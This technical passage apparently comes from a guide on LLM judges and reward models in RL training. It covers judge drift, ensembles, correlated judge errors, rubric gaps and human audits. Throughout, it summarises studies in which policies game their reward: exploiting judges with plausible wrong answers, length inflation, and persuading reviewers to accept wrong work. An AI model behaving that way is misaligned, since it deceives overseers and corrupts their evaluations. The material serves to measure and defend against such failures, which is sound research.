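
A penalty adds a term to the judge's training loss:

loss + (ρ/2) × average of (new score − reference judge's score)²

Here ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the rest of the loss pushes every score upwards with a constant strength g. The total loss is then lowest when the new scores are g/ρ above the reference judge's. If the reference is the previous judge, the scores rise by g/ρ at every update, so 50 updates raise them by 50g/ρ. If the reference is the first judge, the total rise over the whole run is at most g/ρ.

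A penalty for departing from the first judge limits improvement as much as it limits drift. Suppose human labels show that the first judge scores certain answers 0.10 too high, the training loss is half the squared error, and ρ is 1. The new judge will then lower those scores by only 0.05, however many times the team repeats the update. With the previous judge as the reference, each update corrects half of the remaining error, so four updates lower the scores by about 0.094. A reasonable compromise is to penalise departures from the first judge, but replace it as the reference at a planned refresh if human labels show that the newer judge is better. The team should compute the penalty on the policy's recent outputs, since the judge scores those in training.

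This invented example compares the limits for a judge that would, if unrestricted, become more lenient by 0.001 with every policy update. It assumes that scores change in proportion to weights.

| Limit | Added leniency after 100 policy updates | After 500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| One judge update per 10 policy updates | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Moving average with a = 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
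| Penalty towards the previous judge that halves each step | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Penalty towards the first judge with g/ρ = 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Retraining on all past human data works differently. In round k, the team collects a new batch of human labels, Dₖ, and trains a new judge from the same base model on everything collected so far:

judge k = train(base model, D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₖ)

Each judge starts afresh, so errors in the previous judge's weights don't carry over. If the batches are equally large, the newest of k batches makes up 1/k of the data. Labels that are 0.08 too generous in the fourth batch then raise the average label by only 0.02. But the judge most needs to learn about the newest outputs, and they also make up only 1/k of the data. Training takes more compute with every round, but this is the only one of the four limits that gives the judge new information about what people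 want.

### A toy laboratory

*A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) compares several of these limits in a setting small enough to measure exactly. It is a small personal study, published on Sarr's website, and uses no language model. Each output is a sequence of four tokens from a vocabulary of eight, so there are 4,096 possible outputs, each with a fixed true quality. The policy and the judge are small neural networks. By going through every output, a program can compute the policy's average true quality and the judge's rank correlation with true quality without sampling error.

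In the baseline, the judge kept learning from the policy's outputs. Across five runs with different random seeds, true quality rose in the first iteration and then barely moved, while the judge's scores kept rising. By the third iteration, the policy produced almost the same output every time, so it was unlikely to produce anything better.

| Condition | Mean true quality at the end | Judge's rank correlation with true quality |
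|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Frozen judge | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Judge reset to its starting state at intervals | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| One judge update per 10 policy updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| The same, with a small labelled correction | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| Continual correction towards true quality | 2.21 | 0.99 |

The labelled correction used the true quality of a random held-out 5% of outputs. Real teams can't continually correct a judge towards the truth, so the last row is only an upper limit. It does show that better outputs existed than the baseline reached.

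Slower updates worked better than both continual updates and a frozen judge. *RECURSE* similarly found that a judge trained against a frozen checker ended up less accurate than one trained against an updated checker. In the toy laboratory, however, the frozen judge had a higher correlation with true quality than the slowly updated one and still produced a worse policy. The correlation covers all 4,096 outputs, but the policy visits only a few of them, so a judge's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to the rewards it gives in training.

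The true gain may be smaller than reported. Sarr tried judge updates every 2, 5 and 10 policy updates and reported the best result, which favours the method over the baseline. One of the five baseline runs also got stuck at a much lower quality and pulled down the mean. Averaging several judges, which mainly prevented such failures, raised mean quality to 1.75. This suggests that about half the improvement from 1.59 to 1.91 could come from avoiding bad runs. Ten policy updates per judge update is a sensible first setting, but this experiment gives no evidence that it is right for a language model.

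### Four rounds of RLHF

There is better evidence for retraining on accumulated data. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the whole RLHF process four times with small language models. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a large "gold" reward model took the place of people. It had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the reward models that supplied the training reward had 70 million. Each round went like this:

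1. The latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the better answer in each pair.
2. A new reward model learned from the labels, always starting from the same base model.
3. The policy trained against the reward model for 6,000 steps, and every 300 steps the researchers scored its answers to 2,000 unseen instructions with both reward models.

They varied how the rounds were connected and ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

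They compared three ways of choosing the preference data: using only the latest batch, sampling from all batches to keep the total constant, and combining all batches. Combining all batches gave the highest gold scores, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200 from the starting policy. Beyond about 200, the first-round policy's gold score fell below zero, while the fourth-round policies' scores stayed positive under all three methods.

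Combining all the batches may help mostly because it provides more data. By the fourth round, the reward model trained on the combined data had four times as many labels as the others, and more labels reduce overoptimisation even in a single round. Sampling from all batches mixes old and new data without increasing the total, and it did only slightly better than using the latest batch alone. A team that keeps its old labels but trains on a fixed number of labels should therefore expect a much smaller benefit.

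Wolf and colleagues also tried carrying over the old reward models themselves. They averaged the weights of all the reward models so far, giving each the same weight:

φₖ = (φ̃₁ + φ̃₂ + … + φ̃ₖ)/k

where φ̃ᵢ are the weights of the reward model from round i. This did about as well as using the latest reward model alone, and so did averaging the models' scores. Earlier work had found that weight averaging outperforms ensembles, but those models had learned from similar data. Here each model learned from the outputs of a different policy, so the average included models that had never seen the current policy's outputs. With reward models of 160 million parameters, combining the scores of past models came close to combining all the data by the fourth round.

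The choice of starting policy mattered too. The safest option was to return to the original policy at the start of every round and train it against the new reward model. When the researchers continued from the latest policy instead, its mean gold score never exceeded zero in the third and fourth rounds. An intermediate option mixed the weights of the last round's starting policy and its final policy:

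next start = (1 − η) × last start + η × last result

This improved from round to round but could not rescue the runs that had overoptimised most severely.

These results illustrate the weakness of a moving reference. When a round began from the latest or the mixed policy, the KL penalty measured distance from that new starting point, so each round allowed a further departure from the original policy. Later rounds began at a high KL divergence from the original, and faults from earlier rounds stayed in the weights. The experiment tested only policies, but a judge's departures can add up in the same way if the team penalises it only for departing from its predecessor.

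Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every configuration, and gains were small after the third round. Even in the best configuration, the two reward models' score distributions moved apart again at high KL divergences. This was only partly visible in the average scores, because the disagreement was concentrated among high-scoring answers, which influence training most.

Wolf and colleagues also explain why repeated retraining may never settle. They call a reward model stable if a team can train a policy against it, retrain the reward model on that policy's outputs, and get the same reward model back. An existing theorem guarantees that repeated retraining leads to a stable reward model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition. If two answers score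 0.70 and 0.69, raising the second score by 0.02 changes which answer the policy should prefer. Even a strict limit on how much the judge's scores change can therefore allow a large change in what the policy writes.

The gold model also gives the same input the same label every time, whereas people disagree and make mistakes. The results show that accumulating labels helps when the labels are consistent, but not how many human labels a much larger judge would need.

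### Comparing the judge with its predecessor

Teams that use self-rewarding models often have no new human labels. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) uses the previous version of the model to check the current one. Both versions rank five answers to each prompt by reward, which is the log-probability a version gives an answer minus the log-probability the original model gives it. Calculating this reward requires no grading prompt.

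The method then computes a consistency rate, C. For one prompt, this is the share of answer pairs that the two versions put in the same order, assuming no ties. Five answers form ten pairs, so if the versions agree on eight of them, C is 0.8. The researchers average C over all prompts and use it to weight the training loss:

loss = C × (DPO loss with the best answer preferred) + (1 − C) × (DPO loss with the worst answer preferred)

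If C is 1, this is ordinary DPO. If C is 0.5, the two preferences have equal weight and the model learns not to favour either answer. Because C is an average over all prompts, a pair on which the versions agree gets the same weight as one on which they disagree. The limit therefore weakens the whole update when the judge has become erratic.

Wang and colleagues tested this on two models with about 7 billion parameters each. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of questions with known answers.

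| Method | Llama-3, round 1 | Llama-3, round 2 | Llama-2, round 1 | Llama-2, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding without a limit | 81.0% | 80.7% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| With a penalty for departing from a reference model | 81.0% | 81.8% | 48.4% | 48.1% |
| With a fixed C, chosen by hand | 80.9% | 81.3% | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| CREAM | 81.7% | 83.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
| External reward model, helped by known answers | 83.1% | 82.1% | 58.9% | 59.4% |

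Before these rounds, accuracy was 80.2% for Llama-3 and 49.4% for Llama-2. Without a limit, Llama-2 lost more than 9 points in two rounds, and all three limits prevented most or all of that loss. A fixed C did nearly as well as a measured one on Llama-2, which suggests that much of the benefit for that model comes from making the updates weaker, regardless of what the two versions agree on. On Llama-3, measuring C added about 2 points.

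Consistency is also a poor substitute for accuracy. In the second round, successive versions trained with CREAM agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 46% for versions trained without a limit, but the judges still picked the better answer at most 70% of the time. Two versions that share a bias will agree, and C will then give the biased preference nearly its full weight. The external reward model's lead of about 9 points on Llama-2 shows how far a weak judge can fall short in ways that comparing it with its predecessor won't fix.

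### Keeping old answers instead of an old judge

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes back to the original model for a different reason. As a self-rewarding model improves, its worst answers improve along with its best ones. In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, the difference in score between chosen and rejected answers shrank by a factor of nine over four rounds. This weakens the training signal for DPO, which learns from the contrast between the two.

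Their method restores the contrast in two steps. The original model and the current model each write seven answers to a prompt, the current model scores them all, and the lowest-scoring answer becomes the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model. This model also writes seven answers, and its best one becomes the chosen answer if it outscores the current model's best. The current model then trains on the improved pairs.

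With this method, Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4o picked the winners. Ordinary self-rewarding reached 19.7% with a similar amount of computation. Without the future model, the method still reached 29.1% after four rounds, so nearly all of the gain came from the old rejected answers. The advantage was much smaller for the 70-billion-parameter version, which reached 33.7% compared with 32.9% for ordinary self-rewarding.

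Using the original model's answers doesn't limit the judge, because the current model still does all the scoring. If the judge comes to prefer confident answers, the original model's cautious answers will get the lowest scores and training will push the policy further towards confidence. A large difference between chosen and rejected answers makes training more effective at teaching whatever the judge prefers. The original model's answers would be more useful for controlling drift if people labelled some of them to create an anchor set.

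### A slow judge that learns from its own scores

The judge in Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, changes at every training step, but with a learning rate 20 times smaller than the policy's. It is a reward model with 3 billion parameters. After its initial training, the method, called SAVE, uses no further human labels. An added component, the value head, predicts the average score V that the policy's answers to a prompt will get. The method then compares each answer's score R with this prediction:

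advantage = R − V

Updates raise the scores of answers with a positive advantage and lower the rest, which reinforces the reward model's existing judgments. To avoid reinforcing noise, SAVE leaves out answers whose scores are close to V. At the default settings, an answer's score must initially differ from V by about 1.1 for the answer to be included. This threshold reaches zero halfway through the 320 training steps, after which the filter removes nothing.

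Over a run with a 4-billion-parameter policy, the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. Further training on existing preference data instead raised it to 76.4%. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, SAVE's reward model reached 76.7%, or 76.4% when its learning rate was ten times larger. The slower-learning reward model was therefore slightly more accurate, but a difference of 0.3 points could easily be noise.

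In another comparison, Wang and colleagues replaced the value head's prediction with the plain average score of each group of answers, and the reward model's accuracy fell to 69.0% with the smaller policy and 68.6% with the larger one. They kept their settings the same across training variants, so the small learning rate evidently did not prevent a loss of about 7 points within a few hundred steps. A team that slows its judge still has to rescore the anchor set often enough that the judge can't lose that much accuracy between checks.

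## Using several judges at once

Slowing a judge down leaves its original errors in place for the policy to exploit. A common remedy is an ensemble, a group of judges that score the same output. The team can combine their scores into the training reward, so that an output has to score well with several judges. Or it can keep the extra judges out of the reward and track how much they disagree, since a rise in disagreement may mean the policy is producing unfamiliar outputs. These uses conflict, because training on a combined score pushes the policy towards outputs on which the judges agree.

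### Combining scores into a reward

Let r₁, …, rₖ be the scores that k judges give to one output. Three rules are common:

- **Mean:** (r₁ + … + rₖ)/k
- **Minimum:** the lowest of the k scores
- **Penalised mean:** mean − λ × variance, where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets the size of the penalty

Suppose three judges score one answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and all score a second answer 0.6. Both answers have a mean of 0.6, but the minimum is 0.1 for the first and 0.6 for the second. The penalised mean, which subtracts λ times the variance of the scores, is about 0.47 for the first and 0.6 for the second when λ = 1. If all three judges give a bad answer 0.9, every rule gives it 0.9.

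Taking the minimum also requires the judges to use the scale in the same way. If one judge is always 0.1 harsher than the rest, its score will usually be the minimum, and the other judges will have little effect on the result. The correction that Bai and colleagues used for preference models works here too.

### Reward models that differ by a random seed

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested the three rules in Gao and colleagues' setting, with a gold reward model in place of people. Each ensemble had five small reward models with the same pretrained base and training labels. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training data. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

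With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model when the labels were clean, and by about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimisation, but the minimum and the penalised mean did not. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the penalised mean reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger to prevent it, which lowered the gold score considerably. Ensembles of four or five members gave most of the benefit.

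Random label flips are a favourable test, however, because they don't teach every member the same wrong preference, as human labels can. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data and varied the members more. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times. The resulting reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data but often gave their top scores to different summaries from the same set of 16. At the largest size, two models with different pretraining did so 60% of the time, compared with 43% for two with the same pretraining.

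That diversity helped when the reward models picked the best of 64 summaries. The chosen summary beat an ordinary one 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90.0% with an ensemble whose members didn't. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged these comparisons, so it may share some of the ensembles' errors.

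Some exploits worked on every reward model in the ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, about half of its answers came to contain lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was summary quality, and left out numbers when it was factual accuracy. People had slightly preferred longer summaries, so all five reward models learned that preference, and training pushed it far beyond anything in the data. An ensemble's uncertainty estimates are fairly accurate near the training data but too low far from it, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

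### Three model families after self-play

The judges in Zhou's hidden-anchor audit came from three developers, so a shared base model can't explain the failure Zhou found there. The policy trained only on verdicts from its own model, Qwen3-4B. Zhou then had Llama and Gemma judges score the same answers, and counted an answer as accepted only if all three judges accepted it. The table covers wrong answers in one run on the full test set. The row for independent judges shows the product of the three individual rates.

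| Judge | Accepted before training | Accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three, if independent | 24% | 47% |
| All three, measured | 44% | 55% |

This was the mildest of three runs, which averaged 65% after training. The ensemble's discrimination fell from 0.31 to 0.09, partly because it accepted fewer correct answers, about 64%, down from 75%. Requiring unanimity therefore rejected over a third of the correct answers and still accepted most of the wrong ones.

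After training, all three judges accepted the same 581 wrong answers, whereas independent judges with the same individual acceptance rates would have jointly accepted about 497. This excess overlap accounts for only 8 percentage points of the 55% joint acceptance rate, compared with 20 points of the 44% rate before training. The ensemble got worse mainly because each judge, including the two that had no part in the reward, accepted the policy's new errors more often than its earlier ones.

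Putting all three judges into the reward made this worse. On a subset of 128 questions, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, averaged over three runs. A larger Qwen judge outside the ensemble accepted 56% of the wrong answers before training and 85% after, while true accuracy stayed the same.

### The shared-signal argument

Zhou explains these results by supposing that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Let s be the plausibility of a wrong answer, and qᵢ(s) the probability that judge i accepts it. The argument assumes that qᵢ never falls as s rises and that, for a given s, the judges' verdicts are independent. The false-positive rate of a unanimous panel is then

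average of [q₁(s) × … × qₖ(s)] ≥ FPR₁ × … × FPRₖ

because plausible answers raise every judge's probability together. In an invented example, half of the wrong answers look implausible and each of three judges accepts 20% of them. The other half look plausible and each judge accepts 90%. Each judge's overall rate is 55%, so independence predicts that all three will accept 17% of wrong answers. The true figure is (0.2³ + 0.9³)/2, or 37%. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, it becomes 73%.

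Zhou extends this to any monotone rule, such as majority vote or unanimity, in which changing a judge's rejection to an acceptance never makes the panel less likely to accept. If the rule accepts whenever every judge does, its acceptance probability is at least q₁(s) × … × qₖ(s), which approaches 1 wherever all the judges' probabilities do. Part of this is true by definition, since such a rule can't reject what every judge accepts. The assumptions about plausibility explain why training would produce more unanimous acceptances.

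The three judges' acceptances of wrong answers had pairwise correlations of 0.29 to 0.38. A shared signal would produce such correlations, but so could hard questions that confuse every judge. Difficulty alone can't explain why unchanged judges accepted more wrong answers to the same questions after training, so the policy must have changed something that all three respond to. The data don't show that this is a single quality. Llama's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by only 9 points while Qwen's rose by 25, so the judges may share some weaknesses and not others.

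Independence for a given s is less of a problem. Zhou points out that any further positive correlation would only make the ensemble worse. A negative correlation would help, for instance if one judge disliked the confident style that another rewarded.

The theorem also doesn't cover rules that aren't monotone, such as the penalised mean. With λ = 2 and verdicts of 0 or 1, the penalised mean is 0 when all three judges reject and falls to −0.11 when one accepts. It still has the same weakness, because the penalty is zero when the judges agree. To reject an answer that every judge accepts, without also rejecting the correct answers that they all accept, a team needs information beyond the verdicts.

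A unanimous panel can't accept more wrong answers than its strictest member. Llama, the strictest judge, accepted 57% of them, only slightly more than the panel's 55%. The argument therefore rules out escape only when every available judge can be fooled by plausible wrong answers.

### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Recent panels of stronger judges show similar overlap even on outputs that no policy has optimised against them. If ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors, a standard formula gives the panel's effective size:

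effective size = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with known preferences. Each judge was 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. Frontier judges from different companies shared about as many errors as different versions of Gemini did. The correlation between the errors of frontier judges and those of smaller open-weight judges was only 0.07.

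The effective size describes how much the panel's average error varies, but it doesn't predict accuracy. A panel of six frontier and five open-weight judges had an effective size of 3.8 and a majority-vote accuracy of 91.5%, lower than the 93.3% of the three frontier judges. On 300 pairs about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared nine judges from seven developers with 100 human labels per item, on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges and was right on 72.0% of items, while its best member was right on 71.8%. On another dataset the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. Kohli used the same labels to identify the best member, which favours it slightly but can't explain a gap that large. When all nine judges agreed, they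 were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so a panel of similar judges, however large, couldn't be equivalent to more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent judges.

Correlation between judges also matters when a team compares two checkpoints, because ten judges scoring 100 outputs don't provide 1,000 independent observations. On one category of prompts, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference in 79% of samples when they treated every vote as independent, and in 52% when they counted each pair of answers once. The team should average the judges' scores for each output before running any test.

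### Disagreement as a warning

The team can use an ensemble as a detector by having every judge score the policy's new outputs at each checkpoint and recording the average variance between the judges' scores or, for yes-or-no verdicts, the share of outputs on which they split. Eisenstein and colleagues measured something similar during reinforcement learning. Every 2,000 steps, they had pairs of reward models rank the same five summaries, and their rankings agreed less as training went on. Agreement was lowest between models with different pretraining, and it fell most when the KL penalty was weak.

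Coste and colleagues show why the variance between ensemble members has to be kept out of the reward if it is used to detect drift. When the policy trained on the members' mean score, the variance nearly tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. When the reward included a penalty for variance, it rose by only about 20% in the noisy case. The rise was smaller partly because the penalty reduced overoptimisation. But a policy that avoids disagreement can still exploit errors that the members share, and the variance would then give little warning.

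Disagreement between judges can fall as the policy succeeds in exploiting them. In the earlier invented example, the judges split on 48% of the implausible wrong answers and 27% of the plausible ones, or 37.5% overall. Once training has made every wrong answer plausible, they split on only 27%, although the share that all three accept has doubled. If the policy passes through a stage where each judge accepts half of the wrong answers, the share of splits will first rise to 75%. This rise is temporary, so a team that checks too rarely could miss it, and the later fall in disagreement is not evidence of recovery.

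Few studies have tested this warning directly with LLM judges. The nearest recent evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who tracked the share of rubric criteria that the training judge credited and a stronger judge rejected. This one-way measure is easier to interpret than variance because it shows which judge is more generous, but it also misses errors that both judges make.

Judges can disagree for harmless reasons too. In BaitBench, Prasad and colleagues' two judges agreed on about 97% of runs in two kinds of task, but on only 86% in the task with random labels, where they differed on how much noise to tolerate. A shift towards such tasks would raise overall disagreement even if the agent's behaviour stayed the same.

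A system can also give a reward less weight when judges disagree, without changing the score itself. *AgensFlow* (Koenigstein, 2026) describes software for coordinating agents that includes this feature, but the live experiments used one judge, so they don't test it. When judges from three model families rescored the finished runs, an apparent quality gain of 0.052 shrank to 0.012. There were no human labels to compare against, so this shows only that the gain depended heavily on the choice of judge.

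### When another judge earns its cost

Suppose two judges each accept 30% of bad outputs. If their errors are independent, both will accept 9%. If their acceptances have a correlation of 0.5, both will accept

0.3² + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 19.5%

The second judge then catches 35% of the bad outputs that the first accepts, compared with 70% if it were independent. A team can measure this by taking bad outputs from recent audits that the current judge accepted and counting how many the new judge rejects. It should also count the good outputs that the new judge would reject.

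Copies of one judge usually do poorly on this test. When Hossain and colleagues added a second judge that differed from an existing one only in its training seed, the panel's effective size rose by just 0.11. Copies can take little extra compute, though. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three output layers and got about the same gold score as with three separate models. Averaging copies can reduce random error, as it did in Sarr's toy laboratory, but it won't remove a bias that all the copies share.

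Changing the judging procedure can help far more than changing the model. In two runs where a Gemma policy learned to exploit its own verdicts, Zhou required both Gemma and Qwen3-4B to accept each answer, and they still accepted 54% and 61% of the wrong ones. Qwen alone accepted 62% and 64% of wrong answers when it saw the answer, but only 0.5% and 1% when it first solved the problem without seeing the answer. Qwen could use up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning when it solved the problem blind, but only 256 when it saw the answer, so the extra computation may explain part of the difference.

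To give the judges of a research report different procedures, a team might have one check each citation against its source, another rerun the calculations, and a third read only the question and the conclusion. Each would have information that the others lack, although Zhou's experiments don't show how well this works when the answer can't be checked by matching. The team should still keep at least one of these judges out of the reward, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their whole panel.

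## Drift that frozen judges and human audits miss

So far, H, the mean human score, has served as the standard for the judge. But people make mistakes too, and their mistakes add a third term to the gap. If Q is the true quality of the outputs, then

Jₜ − Q = (Jₜ − J₀) + (J₀ − H) + (H − Q)

Q is the score people would give with unlimited time, full information and knowledge of what the output led to. If the last bracket grows during training, the judge and the reviewers can keep agreeing while the outputs get worse. Nobody can measure Q directly, so a team has to know how H can go wrong. Checks can also miss drift in tasks or outputs that nobody sampled.

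### Criteria that leave something out

A judge that applies a rubric perfectly still ignores whatever the rubric omits. Reviewers who use the same rubric ignore the same things, so J₀ and H can match while both are too high.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this in their medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of their two training judges. Their panel of three frontier models compared the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy lost:

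| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid this" criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims.

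The reversal may be smaller than it looks. The prompt without the rubric told the panel to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, which favours the untrained model. The panel included no people. In the science run with the same training judge, the overall rating fell by only about 0.3 points. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), annotators who didn't know which model wrote each answer preferred the trained policy in 50.7% of comparisons and the untrained one in 8.7%, with ties in the rest. But that comparison was small, and the annotators were not experts and might have missed the kind of factual error that the panel penalised.

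A team can look for criteria missing from its rubric by having reviewers give an overall verdict before they see the rubric. If the verdicts get worse while rubric scores rise, the team can use the reviewers' written reasons to decide what to add. Mahmoud and colleagues propose adding more criteria that penalise errors, but they haven't tested this.

The training tasks can also leave out abilities that decline during training. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter multilingual model against a frozen judge that had outscored a much larger model on two judging benchmarks. They then tested the trained model on Indian-language questions whose answers are short phrases from a supplied passage. After 20 training steps, its F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct phrase, had fallen from 50.4 to 17.7.

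The judge read whole answers, so it could have penalised this change. Raj and colleagues suggest that it favoured fuller answers over short quotations, but they didn't measure this. The reward also included penalties for length and repetition, so the judge may not be the only cause. Training the policy to imitate its earlier checkpoint brought the score back to 47.1. The evidence comes from one run and one benchmark, but it takes little effort to keep old checkpoints and test each new one on a fixed set of checkable tasks unlike those in training.

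### A stable score on the anchor set

Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that a judge can pass benchmark validation after a rubric edit and still agree less with the reference labels on other tasks. The mitigations they tested reduced this problem but did not remove it.

The choice of accuracy measure can hide a change even on the anchor examples. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had a small Google Gemma model write arguments about moral dilemmas and judge them in pairs. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the pair counted as a tie in training if the judge's preference depended on the order. Because the policy and the judge shared weights, training changed both.

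The researchers tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated. On the 6,433 pairs where it gave a clear preference both before and after training, its agreement with people went from 82.4% to 82.2%. But the share of all pairs on which it gave no clear preference rose from 33.5% to 47.3%. Counting those pairs as failures, the judge's accuracy fell from about 52% to at most 45%. An anchor check should therefore record ties and order reversals, and report accuracy over all items.

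Meanwhile, the policy became more decisive without becoming more accurate. On ambiguous moral scenarios, reordering the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%, so a team that measured only consistency would have recorded an improvement. But its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it more often accepted the user's framing of a problem. A frozen 31-billion-parameter judge confirmed the direction of that last change.

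The judge's behaviour on human-written arguments was also a poor guide to what it rewarded in training. On those arguments, its overall preference most often matched its preference for rhetoric. On the policy's arguments, it followed rhetoric least and instead tracked how well an argument dealt with opposing views. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained each version once and didn't have people rate the policy's arguments, so they can't say whether the change in the judge caused the policy's decline.

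### People who are persuaded

Reviewers can look for the right things and still accept a wrong answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each story question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run.

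Across three setups, human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. On story questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after with one reward model, and 47% and 70% with another. For programs, the share accepted rose by about 18 points. Evaluators reported that answers contained invented or selectively chosen evidence, and that some programs were hard to read but passed the evaluators' simple tests.

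Later work casts doubt on the cause. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reviewed the original code and found that the reward models never saw the story. The code also truncated the stories given to the policy so much that about 86–88% of the passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. This left the policy little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

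When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the reward hacking disappeared. The reward hacking also disappeared when they used the newer model with the shortened stories, so the missing text may not fully explain the original result. Accuracy stayed close to chance in that case. They reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study.

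Their review seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it doesn't overturn the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these policies. A judge that scores a research report without opening its sources has much the same limitation as a reward model that wasn't given the story, so teams that train agents with such a judge should still take the risk seriously.

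*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues, without experimental evidence, that a feedback loop could make this drift worse once agents are in use. If people check an agent's work less carefully and developers treat approvals as successes, training would favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would encourage people to check even less.

A policy that learns to persuade reviewers can get better audit results without doing better work. Suppose 30% of its outputs are bad both before and after training, but reviewers pass 40% of the bad ones before and 65% after. The share of outputs that reviewers flag as bad will then fall from 18% to 10.5%.

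To detect this, the team can mix some of the policy's wrong answers to checkable tasks into each audit, written in the style of its open-ended work. If reviewers fail only 35% of these, dividing 10.5% by 0.35 gives the true 30%. This assumes that reviewers never fail good outputs and catch the same share of bad ones on both kinds of task. Even if both assumptions hold, with 100 known wrong answers the estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 41%. More time and better access to evidence should also help reviewers, and the team can measure the benefit by having a second group check a few of the same outputs without a time limit.

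### Rare failures

A random sample of 300 trajectories has a 26% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 1,000. If reviewers pass 65% of the bad trajectories they read, the chance that anyone catches the failure is only about 10%. It takes about 3,000 reviews to have a 95% chance of including at least one example. Average scores don't help either, because a failure that turns a score of 1 into 0 once in 1,000 trajectories lowers the mean by only 0.001.

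A frozen judge can help because it checks every trajectory. Suppose a batch of 10,000 contains ten such failures, and the judge flags 90% of them along with 1% of the harmless trajectories. Reviewers then read about 109 flagged trajectories, nine of which contain the failure. But if the judge can't detect the failure, most of the ten examples will probably be among the roughly 9,900 unflagged trajectories, and the team will have to look for them by random sampling.

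A rare failure that training rewards will often become common enough for a later audit to find. A harder problem is a failure that stays rare but does serious damage, such as an agent deleting a user's files once in 1,000 tasks. If the team can describe the failure in advance, a simple program can search every trajectory for it, for instance by looking for deletions outside the working folder. For failures nobody has thought of, the team needs the search for unusual trajectories described earlier, which may miss them.

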